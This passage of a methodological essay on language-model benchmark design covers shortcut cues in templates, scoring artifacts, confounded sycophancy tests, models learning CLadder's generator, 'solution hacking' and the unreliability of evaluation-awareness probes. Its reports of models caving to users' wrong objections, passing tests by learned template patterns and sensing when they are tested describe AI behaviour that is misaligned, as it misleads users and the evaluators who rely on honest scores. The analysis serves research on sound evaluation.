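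A baseline that can't represent sentence structure can also cast doubt on the conclusions of a more elaborate experiment. Prasad and colleagues gave a language model extra training on 20 sentences of one type and measured how much less surprising other sentences became. One type was like "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" and another like "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers." The extra training helped most with new sentences of the same type, and they took this as a sign that the model represented the structure.

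Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the test with an n-gram model that saw at most four words at a time. They also ran it with the original type of model after scrambling the word order of the 20 training sentences. Each baseline showed the effect for six of the seven sentence types. Word order within a template can explain the n-gram result, because cake-type sentences contain "that the" and baker-type ones don't. The scrambled result must come from the choice of words. Both effects were smaller than the original one, and Kodner and Gupta only suppose that together they would account for all of it. But the original experiment set no minimum effect size for success, so the baselines passed by its standard.

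### Fillers that differ in more than meaning

BLiMP measures length in vocabulary entries, so "visit" and "drop by" count as equally long. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so an extra token or a rarer word tends to make the sentence less probable.

Surface differences matter more in Turkish, where one word can consist of a stem and several suffixes ("elmalarıma" means "to my apples"). Two sentences that differ in a single word can still differ in their number of characters, tokens and suffixes. In *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models*, Başar and Bisazza (2026) tested five models on TurBLiMP, a Turkish counterpart of BLiMP with 16,000 pairs. They tried to predict how strongly each model favored the acceptable sentence from differences in the number of characters, words, tokens and meaningful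 parts (stems and suffixes).

The four counts explained only 11% to 22% of the variation, but their effects had consistent directions. All five models favored the acceptable sentence more strongly when it had a larger number of meaningful parts. The four models that predict text from left to right also favored it more when it had fewer characters.

Başar and Bisazza then looked at which suffixes appeared where. One group of pairs requires choosing between two suffixes that turn a verb into a noun, and one of them was correct more often. A model could score well just by favoring that suffix, as the "not" program did in the original quiz. They balanced six groups of pairs so that each alternative was correct half the time. The scores of Qwen 2.5 and the Turkish model cosmosGPT fell by about three points, while the other three models' scores barely changed.

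The imbalance did leave a cue in the test, but it probably contributed little to the two models' performance. They had scored 94% and 87%, so a three-point drop is a small part of their gain over guessing. Only cosmosGPT's drop was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and one such result in five tests is weak evidence. The paper's conclusion that a substantial part of the performance came from the imbalance is too strong.

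### Scoring by probability

Even when a pair has no cue in it, the scoring rule can favor one sentence for the wrong reason. Warstadt and colleagues give the example "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". A model might assign the correct sentence a higher probability just because "are numerous" is much more common than "is numerous", even if it didn't rate "are" as more likely than "is" after "The cats". They therefore also scored models only on their prediction at the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. The averages hardly changed, but one of the neural models did much better on agreement, so the words at the ends of the sentences had apparently been reversing its correct choices.

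Multiple-choice items have a related problem, the surface form competition mentioned earlier, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. Suppose that a test offers "windowsill" and "kitchen" as places for the cat, and a model gives these probabilities to what comes next:

| Continuation | Probability | Offered as an option? |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.30 | Yes |
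| window ledge | 0.25 | No |
| windowsill | 0.20 | Yes |
| window sill | 0.15 | No |
| anything else | 0.10 | No |

The model puts 60% on the right place, but the scoring rule compares 0.30 with 0.20 and records "kitchen". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \left( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right)$$

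where $x$ is the question, $\ell$ is an option and $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as that option, including the option itself. Here it is (0.60 − 0.20) + (0.30 − 0.30) = 0.40. Competition usually looks like a handicap, but it can also help. If "kitchen" were the right answer, the model would get a point for a place it thinks half as likely as the windowsill.

### A frame that suits some fillers better

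Researchers who study social bias often insert the names of different groups into the same sentence template and check whether a model's output changes. Since the rest of the sentence is identical, any difference seems to come from the group. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six racial groups, using sentences such as "A [group] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." The models labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. For each group, the researchers computed how often a model wrongly labeled sentences negative, then subtracted the average over all groups.

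Models tended to mislabel sentences about White people as negative more often than average. The pattern appeared in three sets of templates, though more weakly in some, and in both models trained for the task and models that were only prompted. Taken at face value, this result means that language models are biased against White people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues think the template causes this result. American texts often mention race when a person isn't White and omit it when the person is, so "Black president" is an ordinary phrase and "White president" an odd one. The template is the same for every group, but how natural it sounds depends on the group named. They found similar irregularities with the unstated defaults for gender and sexuality, which fits. They haven't tested the explanation directly, since that would mean training a model from scratch on text that mentions race consistently.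 Alternatively, phrases like "White heritage" may occur mostly in writing about racism, so the models may have learned a real association with negative text. Under either explanation, the result is weak evidence of how the models treat people whose race the text doesn't mention.

### Features that change along with the one under test

A template can also differ between conditions in ways its author overlooked. SycEval measures sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. It compared objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it. On a set of math problems, sycophancy was 61.75% with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and the paper attributed the gap to timing.

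Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed another difference between the templates. Someone who objects before the model has answered has to name an answer to argue for. The late objections came in four strengths, and the two mildest only told the model that it was wrong. Timing and naming therefore varied together. The researchers wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and measured how often models ended up with the answer the user had asserted:

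| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 points | −33.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 points | +20.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 points | −14.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 points | +5.7 points (not significant) |

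When an objection named an answer, every model was more likely to adopt it. With naming held fixed, the timing effect reversed in three of the five rows. For Llama in the free-form test, the effect of naming was almost 50 points at the two mildest objection strengths but only a few points at the other two, where SycEval's late objections already name an answer.

The position of an instruction also mattered. Many benchmarks include an instruction to reply in a fixed format so that a program can grade the answer. Moving that instruction from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, but this comparison used only 36 questions, and the instruction's wording changed slightly with the move. In the free-form test, where the researchers moved the instruction without changing its wording, caving fell by 5.1 points in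 Llama and didn't change in Qwen3-4B.

These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in stronger models. The design flaw is in the templates, so it applies to stronger models too. SycEval's published gap pools all four strengths, so the missing answers can explain some of it but not necessarily all.

### Learning the template

Generating new items with a program protects a test from memorization, but not from a model that learns how the program works. Models trained on HANS-like items and on the Alice puzzle did this, as described earlier. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue that models have also learned how CLadder's generator works. CLadder is the set of yes/no questions about cause and effect whose words Yu and Zhou replaced with placeholders, and its generator has been public since 2023.

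A solver can answer the question about coffee and the alarm by comparing the two percentages and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This method is correct if nothing else influences both coffee drinking and the alarm. Otherwise, a careful solver has to correct for that influence, and some CLadder questions supply as many as seven probabilities. But comparing just the first two still gives the right answer to nearly all questions of this type.

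Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the text. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues had found CLadder to be among the benchmarks least predictable from its words, so checking single words and word pairs isn't enough to find a pattern in the numbers. Clarke's team also trained four open models, which had scored between 52% and 64%, on CLadder questions. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000, whether they had 3 billion parameters or 32 billion.

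This shows that a model can learn to pass CLadder from its template. It is harder to tell whether the leading models did so. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of what causes what from each question, five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, which suggests that the models weren't working everything out from the text. But a model that has never seen CLadder can also answer some questions about smoking or vaccines from general knowledge.

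Newer models also score higher on CLadder. The researchers connect this with exposure to its data, but general improvement would have the same effect. On CounterBench, a separate test with a similar design, the leading models scored about 50%, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. If the leading models had learned the same patterns as the forest, they should have done better on CounterBench too, so they probably rely on something else on CLadder.

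### Right answers by other routes

Some shortcuts don't depend on the wording. If the solutions of an equation are small whole numbers, a solver can find them by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, however the problem is worded. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer that a model reaches by guessing, searching or listing candidates instead of carrying out the step the problem is meant to test.

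An AI judge, calibrated on experts' verdicts, read models' solutions to science and mathematics problems. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of those to academic Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult questions. Among answers counted as correct, it flagged between 8.2% and 44.1%, depending on the model.

The judge is only roughly accurate. On 300 solutions that experts had labeled, it found 61% of those the experts considered hacked, so Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. But the judge flagged 32.4% of the solutions in total, compared with the experts' 35.2%, so about a third of its flags must have been on solutions the experts accepted. The overall rates may be about right, and they aren't clearly too low.

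What should count as a shortcut is also debatable. In one problem, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as hacking because a search replaced the number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves the answer. As with the two-part rule for the passive, whether this method is a shortcut depends on what the problem is meant to test. If the problem is meant to test whether a solver can find the primes, the model's solution is legitimate.

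### Checks for designers

To find rules that fit the frame, a designer can write down the simplest ones and run each on every template separately. Kodner and Gupta recommend baselines that have no access to sentence structure, such as an n-gram model. These are easy to run but not sufficient, because BLiMP's 5-gram model scored far below chance on the agreement pairs with a noun between the subject and the verb, which the leftmost-noun rule solves perfectly. When a rule succeeds, the designer can add a sentence that breaks it, such as the one about the cat by the door.

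Natural sentences offer more variety than templates. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) edits existing sentences to make 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. The pairs test words like "anymore", which fits "She does not drink milk anymore" but not "She drinks milk anymore". A 5-gram model still scored 62.3% on the English pairs and 89.5% on the Finnish ones, so the Finnish pairs are much easier to solve from local patterns. Large multilingual models had most trouble with less widely used languages and with pairs that the n-gram model couldn't solve, which is a reason to report those pairs separately. Editing can also produce pairs that don't show the intended contrast. In an audit of 17 languages, reviewers flagged this problem in 9.6% of their judgments, and in 30% for English. The researchers then corrected or discarded the flagged pairs.

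The designer can check the fillers by comparing length, frequency and number of tokens between the right and wrong versions, and can make every filler right as often as wrong. Tokens need to be counted separately for each model, because a pair that matches for one model may not match for another. Başar and Bisazza found that Qwen 2.5 split 54% of their sample of Turkish words into more pieces than the words have meaningful parts, while another model split 82% into fewer.

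When answers are scored by probability, a simple test can rule out that competition changed the choice. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two leading options and $m$ the total probability of all strings that aren't options. Even if all those strings were other wordings of the runner-up, it would reach only $p_2 + m$, so the choice stands if $m < p_1 - p_2$. In the windowsill example, $m$ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, so competition could have changed the choice. Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by dividing each option's probability by its probability in that kind of task before the model sees the question. If "kitchen" has a probability of 0.15 without the story and "windowsill" 0.05, the story has doubled the first (0.30/0.15) and quadrupled the second (0.20/0.05), so "windowsill" wins. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied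 Domains* recommends keeping the format consistent, including the space before an answer, and trying several response formats. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP, adds that human validation of the pairs doesn't settle this question, because comparisons between models also depend on how the sentences are scored.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that bias templates test "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO", or use a neutral placeholder. The comparison is imperfect because "a CEO" may represent a mixture of people, not only the default group. They regard data that takes group membership from records about the speaker or subject, rather than from a label in the sentence, as more natural.

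Gupta and colleagues advise designers of sycophancy tests to compare the conditions side by side for any difference besides the feature under test, and to write the missing version if they find one. They also recommend separate figures for how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong and how often it accepts a correction from a user who is right. When they moved the format instruction in the free-form test, Llama's rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while the pooled figure fell by only about five points.

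If a program generates the items, its author can keep both the program and its output private. If they are already public, Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. Another useful check is to delete information that the answer requires, provided the designer has confirmed that nobody could answer without it from general knowledge.

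Addressing shortcuts that don't depend on wording requires grading the method as well as the answer, or telling the model to abstain when it can't justify an answer. Ren and colleagues tried an abstention instruction on difficult mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the time. But the share of answers that the judge rated both correct and properly derived also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. So nearly half of the lost accuracy came from solutions that the judge would have accepted.

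## What does testing with one wording cost?

Holding the wording fixed keeps it from giving away answers, but the score then shows only how well a model handles that wording. A model that gets 95% on 1,000 items built from "The [animal] is in the [place]" might do much worse on "In the [place] there is a [animal]", and the test would not show it.

### Wordings are a sample

Psychologists who study language ran into this problem long before language models existed, and Herbert Clark named it in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose a researcher shows people 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they recognize the nouns faster. The usual analysis at the time checked whether the difference would hold for other people, but treated the 40 words as if no others existed. If a few of the nouns happened to be unusually easy, a repeat with 40 other words could give the opposite result,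 however many people took part.

Statisticians call an effect fixed if they assume it stays the same from one experiment to the next, and random if it depends on which members of a larger population the experiment includes. Differences between participants are random effects, because the next experiment will have other participants. Clark argued that researchers should treat words and sentences the same way. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that there are too many possible sentences to list, so an experiment can only include a sample.

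Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the statistics with a cat-food trial. A pet-food maker compares two recipes over 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening. The cats eat about 107 grams of recipe 2 per meal and 93 grams of recipe 1. A simple test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives p = 0.09, mild evidence for recipe 2. But only seven cats took part, with eight meals each, so the evidence is weaker than 56 different cats would provide. Some cats eat more of everything, which has little effect on the comparison because every cat got both recipes. Others prefer one recipe, and if a few of the seven happened to prefer recipe 2, they may account for its lead.

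The same reasoning applies to benchmarks, with models in place of recipes and wordings in place of cats. Suppose three models get these (invented) scores on the same questions in two wordings:

| Model | "The cat is in the garden" | "In the garden there is a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 65% | 75% |

Model A leads B by 10 points in both wordings, so either wording is enough to rank those two. But A leads C by 15 points with "The cat is in the garden" and trails it by 5 with the other wording. A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that A is much better than C, and adding more items in that wording would only make the researcher more confident.

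A mixed model, which is a statistical model with both fixed and random effects, separates these kinds of variation. In its simplest form it describes the score of model $m$ with wording $w$ as

$$y_{mw} = \mu + a_m + b_w + c_{mw} + e$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better or worse than average the model is, $b_w$ is how easy the wording is for every model, $c_{mw}$ is how much the wording favors this particular model, and $e$ is whatever is left over. The analysis treats $a_m$ as fixed, and $b_w$ and $c_{mw}$ as random. It estimates how widely the random terms vary and uses that to set the margin of error for the differences between models. If $c_{mw}$ varies a lot, a lead has to be larger, or hold in more wordings, before it counts as evidence that one model is better.

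Leaving out the random terms can greatly increase false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in simulations that tests which allow only for differences between people, or only between items, can in extreme cases produce false positives at least ten times as often as they should. Barr and colleagues found that including $b_w$ but omitting $c_{mw}$ can also produce very high false-positive rates.

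Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, discuss another remedy, controlling the variation between items through matching or counterbalancing. The matched pairs described earlier do this by giving both members of a pair nearly the same wording, so $b_w$ cancels. But $c_{mw}$ doesn't cancel, because a frame that suits one model suits it in every pair built on that frame.

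### Counting variants of a template

A program can turn 100 templates into thousands of items, but items from the same template aren't independent. If a model can solve a word problem about Maria's 12 apples, it can probably solve the same problem about Ivan's 15 pears, so the second answer adds little information.

Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if the model always gets either every variant right or every variant wrong. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $m$ variants has variance

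$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left(m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1 + (m-1)r\right)$$

because each of the $m$ results contributes its own variance, and each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs contributes a covariance of $r\sigma^2$. With independent results, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor $1 + (m-1)r$ is called the design effect, and dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

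If a test set has 100 templates with 50 variants each and $r$ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so its 5,000 items give about as much precision as 196 independent ones. GSM-Symbolic has this many templates and variants, but the value of $r$ is an assumption. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.6 points with 5,000 independent items and 2.9 points with 196. One item from each template would give a standard error of 4 points, so the other 4,900 items reduce it by only a little over a quarter.

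More variants hardly help. With 1,000 variants per template, the 100,000 items would still be worth fewer than 200. More templates help a great deal, even if the total stays at 5,000 items:

| Templates | Variants of each | Design effect | Worth in independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25.5 | 196 |
| 500 | 10 | 5.5 | 909 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 1.5 | 3,333 |

With only one template, any number of items gives no more information than $1/r$ independent items, which is two in this example. The researcher can't detect this, because estimating $r$ requires at least two templates. The usual margin of error, calculated as if the items were independent, will be too small.

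This calculation applies to claims about a model's accuracy on problems of the same general kind. A comparison of two models on the same items depends instead on how strongly the differences between their results are correlated within a template. If some templates are just harder for both models, those differences aren't correlated, and each variant counts almost as much as an independent item.

### The same tasks in 36 framings

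*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much one choice of wording can affect a result. The study concerns evaluation awareness, which Devbunova also studied. Researchers commonly build a probe for it by recording a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that read like ordinary use, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a direction in activation space, and they score the model by how well new prompts separate along it. They then compare scores across models. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that scores rise with model size, while Manek reported the opposite.

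The method requires prompts that announce a test, but doesn't specify how to word them. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task inside the framing was identical, character for character. For each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, he computed a direction from each pair and scored it on the same 400 prompts. The score was the distance of the AUC from 0.5, at the layer where that distance was largest.

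Three of the pairs shared an evaluation framing and differed only in the ordinary-use framing. Their correlations between score and model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. A researcher who used only one pair could have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested, less aware or neither, depending on the choice of a sentence or two.

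With only four models, large correlations can arise by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 prompts in half and found that each pair of framings produced much the same trend on both halves (a reliability of 0.874). So the trends depend on the framing, not on which prompts were in the set. They may still be weak evidence about size in general, because a trend across four models can be perfectly repeatable and still not hold for a fifth. Correlations in two other model families were also both negative and positive, ranging from −0.62 to +0.999 for six Qwen3 models and from −0.84 to +0.995 for four OLMo-2 models.

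A critic could object that Noël's framings are more varied than the ones researchers would normally write. Noël replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within his range, but this is a weak defense because his range runs from −0.988 to +0.939 and would include nearly any correlation. The directions themselves are better evidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.9995 when they were built from the same framings but different tasks, and 0.37 when they were built from different framings.

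### How reliable is a score?

Noël then divided the variance of the scores among its sources. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. The interaction of model and framing, $c_{mw}$ in the mixed model, accounted for much more, so the models' ranking changed with the framing.

A reliability coefficient summarizes what this does to a comparison. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in two studies that each chose their own framings and items. At 1, the studies would agree perfectly about the differences between models, and at 0 the results of one would be useless for predicting those of the other. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of items, the coefficient is

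$$\frac{1}{1 + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)}$$

where $F$ and $I$ measure how much the framings and the items favor particular models, and $R$ is the remaining error. All three are variances, in multiples of the variance between models. Noël's results are as follows:

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One framing, one block of items | 0.018 |
| One framing, unlimited items | 0.021 |
| Unlimited framings, the items of the study | 0.541 |

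The formula explains the difference. Noël's figures imply that $F$ is about 46 and $I$ about 3.4. With unlimited items, the only remaining error term is $F$, so reliability is 1/(1 + 46) ≈ 0.021. With unlimited framings, only $I$ remains. The study's four blocks of items reduce it to 3.4/4 = 0.85, so reliability is 1/(1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.54. Researchers often ask for a reliability of 0.80, which would take both more framings and more items.

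Noël puts the minimum at about nine framings, while current practice uses one. That figure assumes that models differ as much as their published scores suggest. With the smaller differences he measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would be enough with his items. For OLMo-2, he used the measured differences and got a minimum of ten.

The 0.8% can't be assumed to hold for such probes in general. The four models belong to one family, and models that barely differ are hard to separate with any measure. On the three families, the reliability of a one-framing study ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. Even the highest value is poor, and Noël acknowledges that the exact figures don't carry over from one family to another.

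Besides the framing, the results depended on details that published descriptions of the method leave out, such as which tokens to average over and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël tried 12 versions consistent with those descriptions, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in an analysis that included it. Among the 400 scoring prompts, the "testing" ones are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real users' requests. A classifier given only their words distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. The prompts therefore mix format with purpose, which Devbunova's crossed design was meant to separate.

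Noël concludes that a score from one framing can't support a comparison between models, but not that models are unaware of being tested. He advises researchers to publish the score for every framing, since an average hides how much the scores differ. He also advises them to score, as a baseline, a direction that carries no information about evaluation, and to state the details that others have left out.

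### When an edit changes more than one thing

Wording causes a related problem in experiments that change a single word. To test whether a model treats men and women differently, a researcher might replace "male" with "female" in a patient's description and see whether the diagnosis changes. Everything else is identical, so a different diagnosis seems to be due to gender.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question, with the gender left alone, changed 14.1%. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the changes after the gender swap may reflect the model's sensitivity to any edit.

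They describe every such edit as a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics. Replacing "male" with "female" is an exact edit to the text, but besides the patient's gender it changes the tokens in the prompt, how common the phrase is, and whatever else the model associates with the new word. A prompt can also convey gender in many ways, such as pronouns, names or an explicit label, and each might have a different effect.

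Their remedy is a paraphrase baseline. They reword the prompt without changing the factor under test, measure how much the output changes, and check whether the real edit changes it more. The paraphrase has to change about as much of the prompt as the edit does. Yang and colleagues found that one model's answers to a question about managing an illness at home changed 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a paraphrase of half the prompt would make the edit look harmless, and the opposite mismatch would make an extensive edit look important.

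They applied this baseline to MedPerturb, which had concluded that gender and writing style affect models' medical advice more than they affect experts' advice. They ran 120 tests, combining four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding colorful language), three yes/no questions, five measures of change and two Llama models. Only five tests were significant. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

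A test this strict might miss real effects, so the researchers checked that it could find one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than under paraphrase. In a more realistic test, two Qwen3 models read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. The effect was highly significant, but it rarely changed the answer because the models were usually almost certain. The gender swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

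The biographies show that the share of changed answers is a weak measure because it ignores the direction of the changes. If paraphrases change answers at random and the gender swap always changes them toward less treatment for women, both could change 14% of the answers, but only the gender swap would be discrimination. MedPerturb is also weak evidence against gender effects, since it has only 100 patient descriptions. Yang and colleagues point out that paraphrasing a medical text may alter its meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects. They interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

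### Do scores survive rewording?

One wording is usually enough if rewording the questions hardly changes benchmark scores. The 2026 evidence on whether it does is mixed, and the results depend on what the researchers reworded.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model rewrite three benchmarks in two ways, by replacing words with synonyms and by changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They tested 23 models on each version:

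| Benchmark | Drop with synonyms | Drop with new sentence structure | Agreement of rankings (synonyms / structure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| AMEGA (medical cases, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 / 0.87 |

The last column gives Kendall's τ between the models' rankings on the original and reworded tests, where 1 means the same order. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface patterns of words and that leaderboards are brittle.

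Part of the 7.72-point drop on MMLU may come from questions that the rewording damaged, as one of their own examples suggests. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewording changed this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, so a psychology student might also hesitate over the new versions. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more on MMLU, but a small model that scores 13% can't drop much further. The rewording lowered scores more on MMLU than on the other benchmarks, but it hardly changed the ranking of models there, so it did little harm to comparisons between them.

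*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects from paraphrasing than Kostić and colleagues did. Romanou and colleagues changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in score that each type of change caused. Typos, stray spaces and other changes to words lowered the eight models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points on average. Paraphrasing the question lowered the scores of seven models by at most 1.2 points, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. Kostić and colleagues had also changed the answer options, one word at a time, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model might also make questions easier, by putting them in more standard language.

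They also report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change in the order, including two models with nearly equal scores swapping positions, and the prompt changes include typos and stray quotation marks as well as paraphrases.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* examines how the wording of training data affects benchmark scores. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after a language model had translated it into Spanish and back, so the two models read the same facts in different words. With the usual scoring by probability, the model trained on the original text scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and the other scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, they scored 44.5% and 40.1%, respectively.

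The researchers' alternative, ParaEval, has a language model write five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and gives each option the probability of its most likely version. This tests whether a model gives the right answer a high probability in at least one wording, whereas averaging over the paraphrases would test whether it does so in all of them. With ParaEval, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3% on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, the 4.4-point gap became a 1.3-point gap in favor of the model trained on the translated text. Most of the original difference therefore came from the probability each model gave to the benchmark's particular wording.

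They also tried replacing only the right option with its most likely paraphrase, which raised accuracy on ARC by 8 to 14 points. Replacing only the wrong options lowered it by 12 or 13. The researchers take the rise as a sign that models know many answers that standard scoring marks as wrong. But an option scored by the most likely of six wordings will do better than an option with only one, whether or not the model knows the answer. When every option had the same number of wordings, the first model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell slightly. That drop fits another of their findings, that the model had been helped by clumsily worded wrong options, an ordinary surface-form cue. The experiment is strong evidence that wording moves scores by several points, but weak evidence that models know more than standard scoring shows.

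ParaEval applies to tests that compare the probabilities of whole answers, not to chatbots that reply with a letter. *Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues, uses seven models and six benchmarks to examine how much prompt sensitivity reflects a weakness of models and how much is a by-product of the way researchers evaluate them. ParaEval's results suggest that a good part of it is a by-product when tests compare whole-answer probabilities.

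### Odd sentences and missing ones

Strict control over wording tends to produce unnatural sentences. A designer who needs two sentences with the same length, the same words and opposite answers has few to choose from, and some will be awkward. A model may get these wrong for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a person may be confused by "ladder of necessities" in place of "hierarchy of needs".

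A fixed frame leaves out other ways of expressing what it tests. A negation test built on "The [animal] is not in the [place]" covers only "not", but English speakers also use "never", "hardly", "without", "nobody" and "failed to". A model could handle "not" perfectly and still misread "failed to". Generating another 10,000 items from the frame wouldn't reveal this, because they would all use "not".

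### Fixed within a comparison, varied across comparisons

Designers can keep most of the benefit of fixed wording while using more than one wording. The wording needs to be identical only within a comparison, such as a matched pair or a group of four crossed items, and can change between comparisons.

In the dog-and-cat quiz, a designer with room for 400 items could make 100 crossed groups of four, each with two stories and two statements. If all 100 groups use the frame "The [animal] is in the [place]" and $r$ is 0.5, they give only about as much evidence about other wordings as two independent groups would. With 20 frames and five groups in each, the design effect falls to 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 400 items give as much evidence as about 33 independent groups. The frames could include "In the [place] there is a [animal]" and "Anyone looking for the [animal] should try the [place]". Every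 group is still balanced, so the quiz still protects against shared cues.

Researchers should test every model on every frame, so they can tell whether a frame is hard for all models or favors a particular one, and whether one model's lead over another holds in most frames. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to include such variation in the score in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*. They wrote between 8 and 18 instruction templates for each of five language tasks, in English and Japanese. Their "Sharpe score", named after a measure of investment returns relative to risk, takes into account how much a model's results vary across templates. A single number is convenient for a leaderboard, but it can't show which templates a model failed on, so Noël's advice to publish the score for each framing is better for anyone trying to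 understand a result.

The frames have to mean the same thing, or the variation between them will include real differences in the questions. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of change and three experts check the riskiest kinds, such as deleted words. If one language model writes all the frames, they may share its habits and vary less than they appear to. No list of frames is a random sample of English, so a mixed model's margin of error covers only wordings similar to those in the test.

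The same principle applies to experiments that edit one factor, which should express that factor in several ways, such as with a pronoun, a name and an explicit label. If the effect appears with each of them, it's unlikely to come from a particular word. Comparing against a paraphrase baseline takes less work, but it shows only whether the edit has a larger effect than an ordinary change of wording.

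### When one wording is enough

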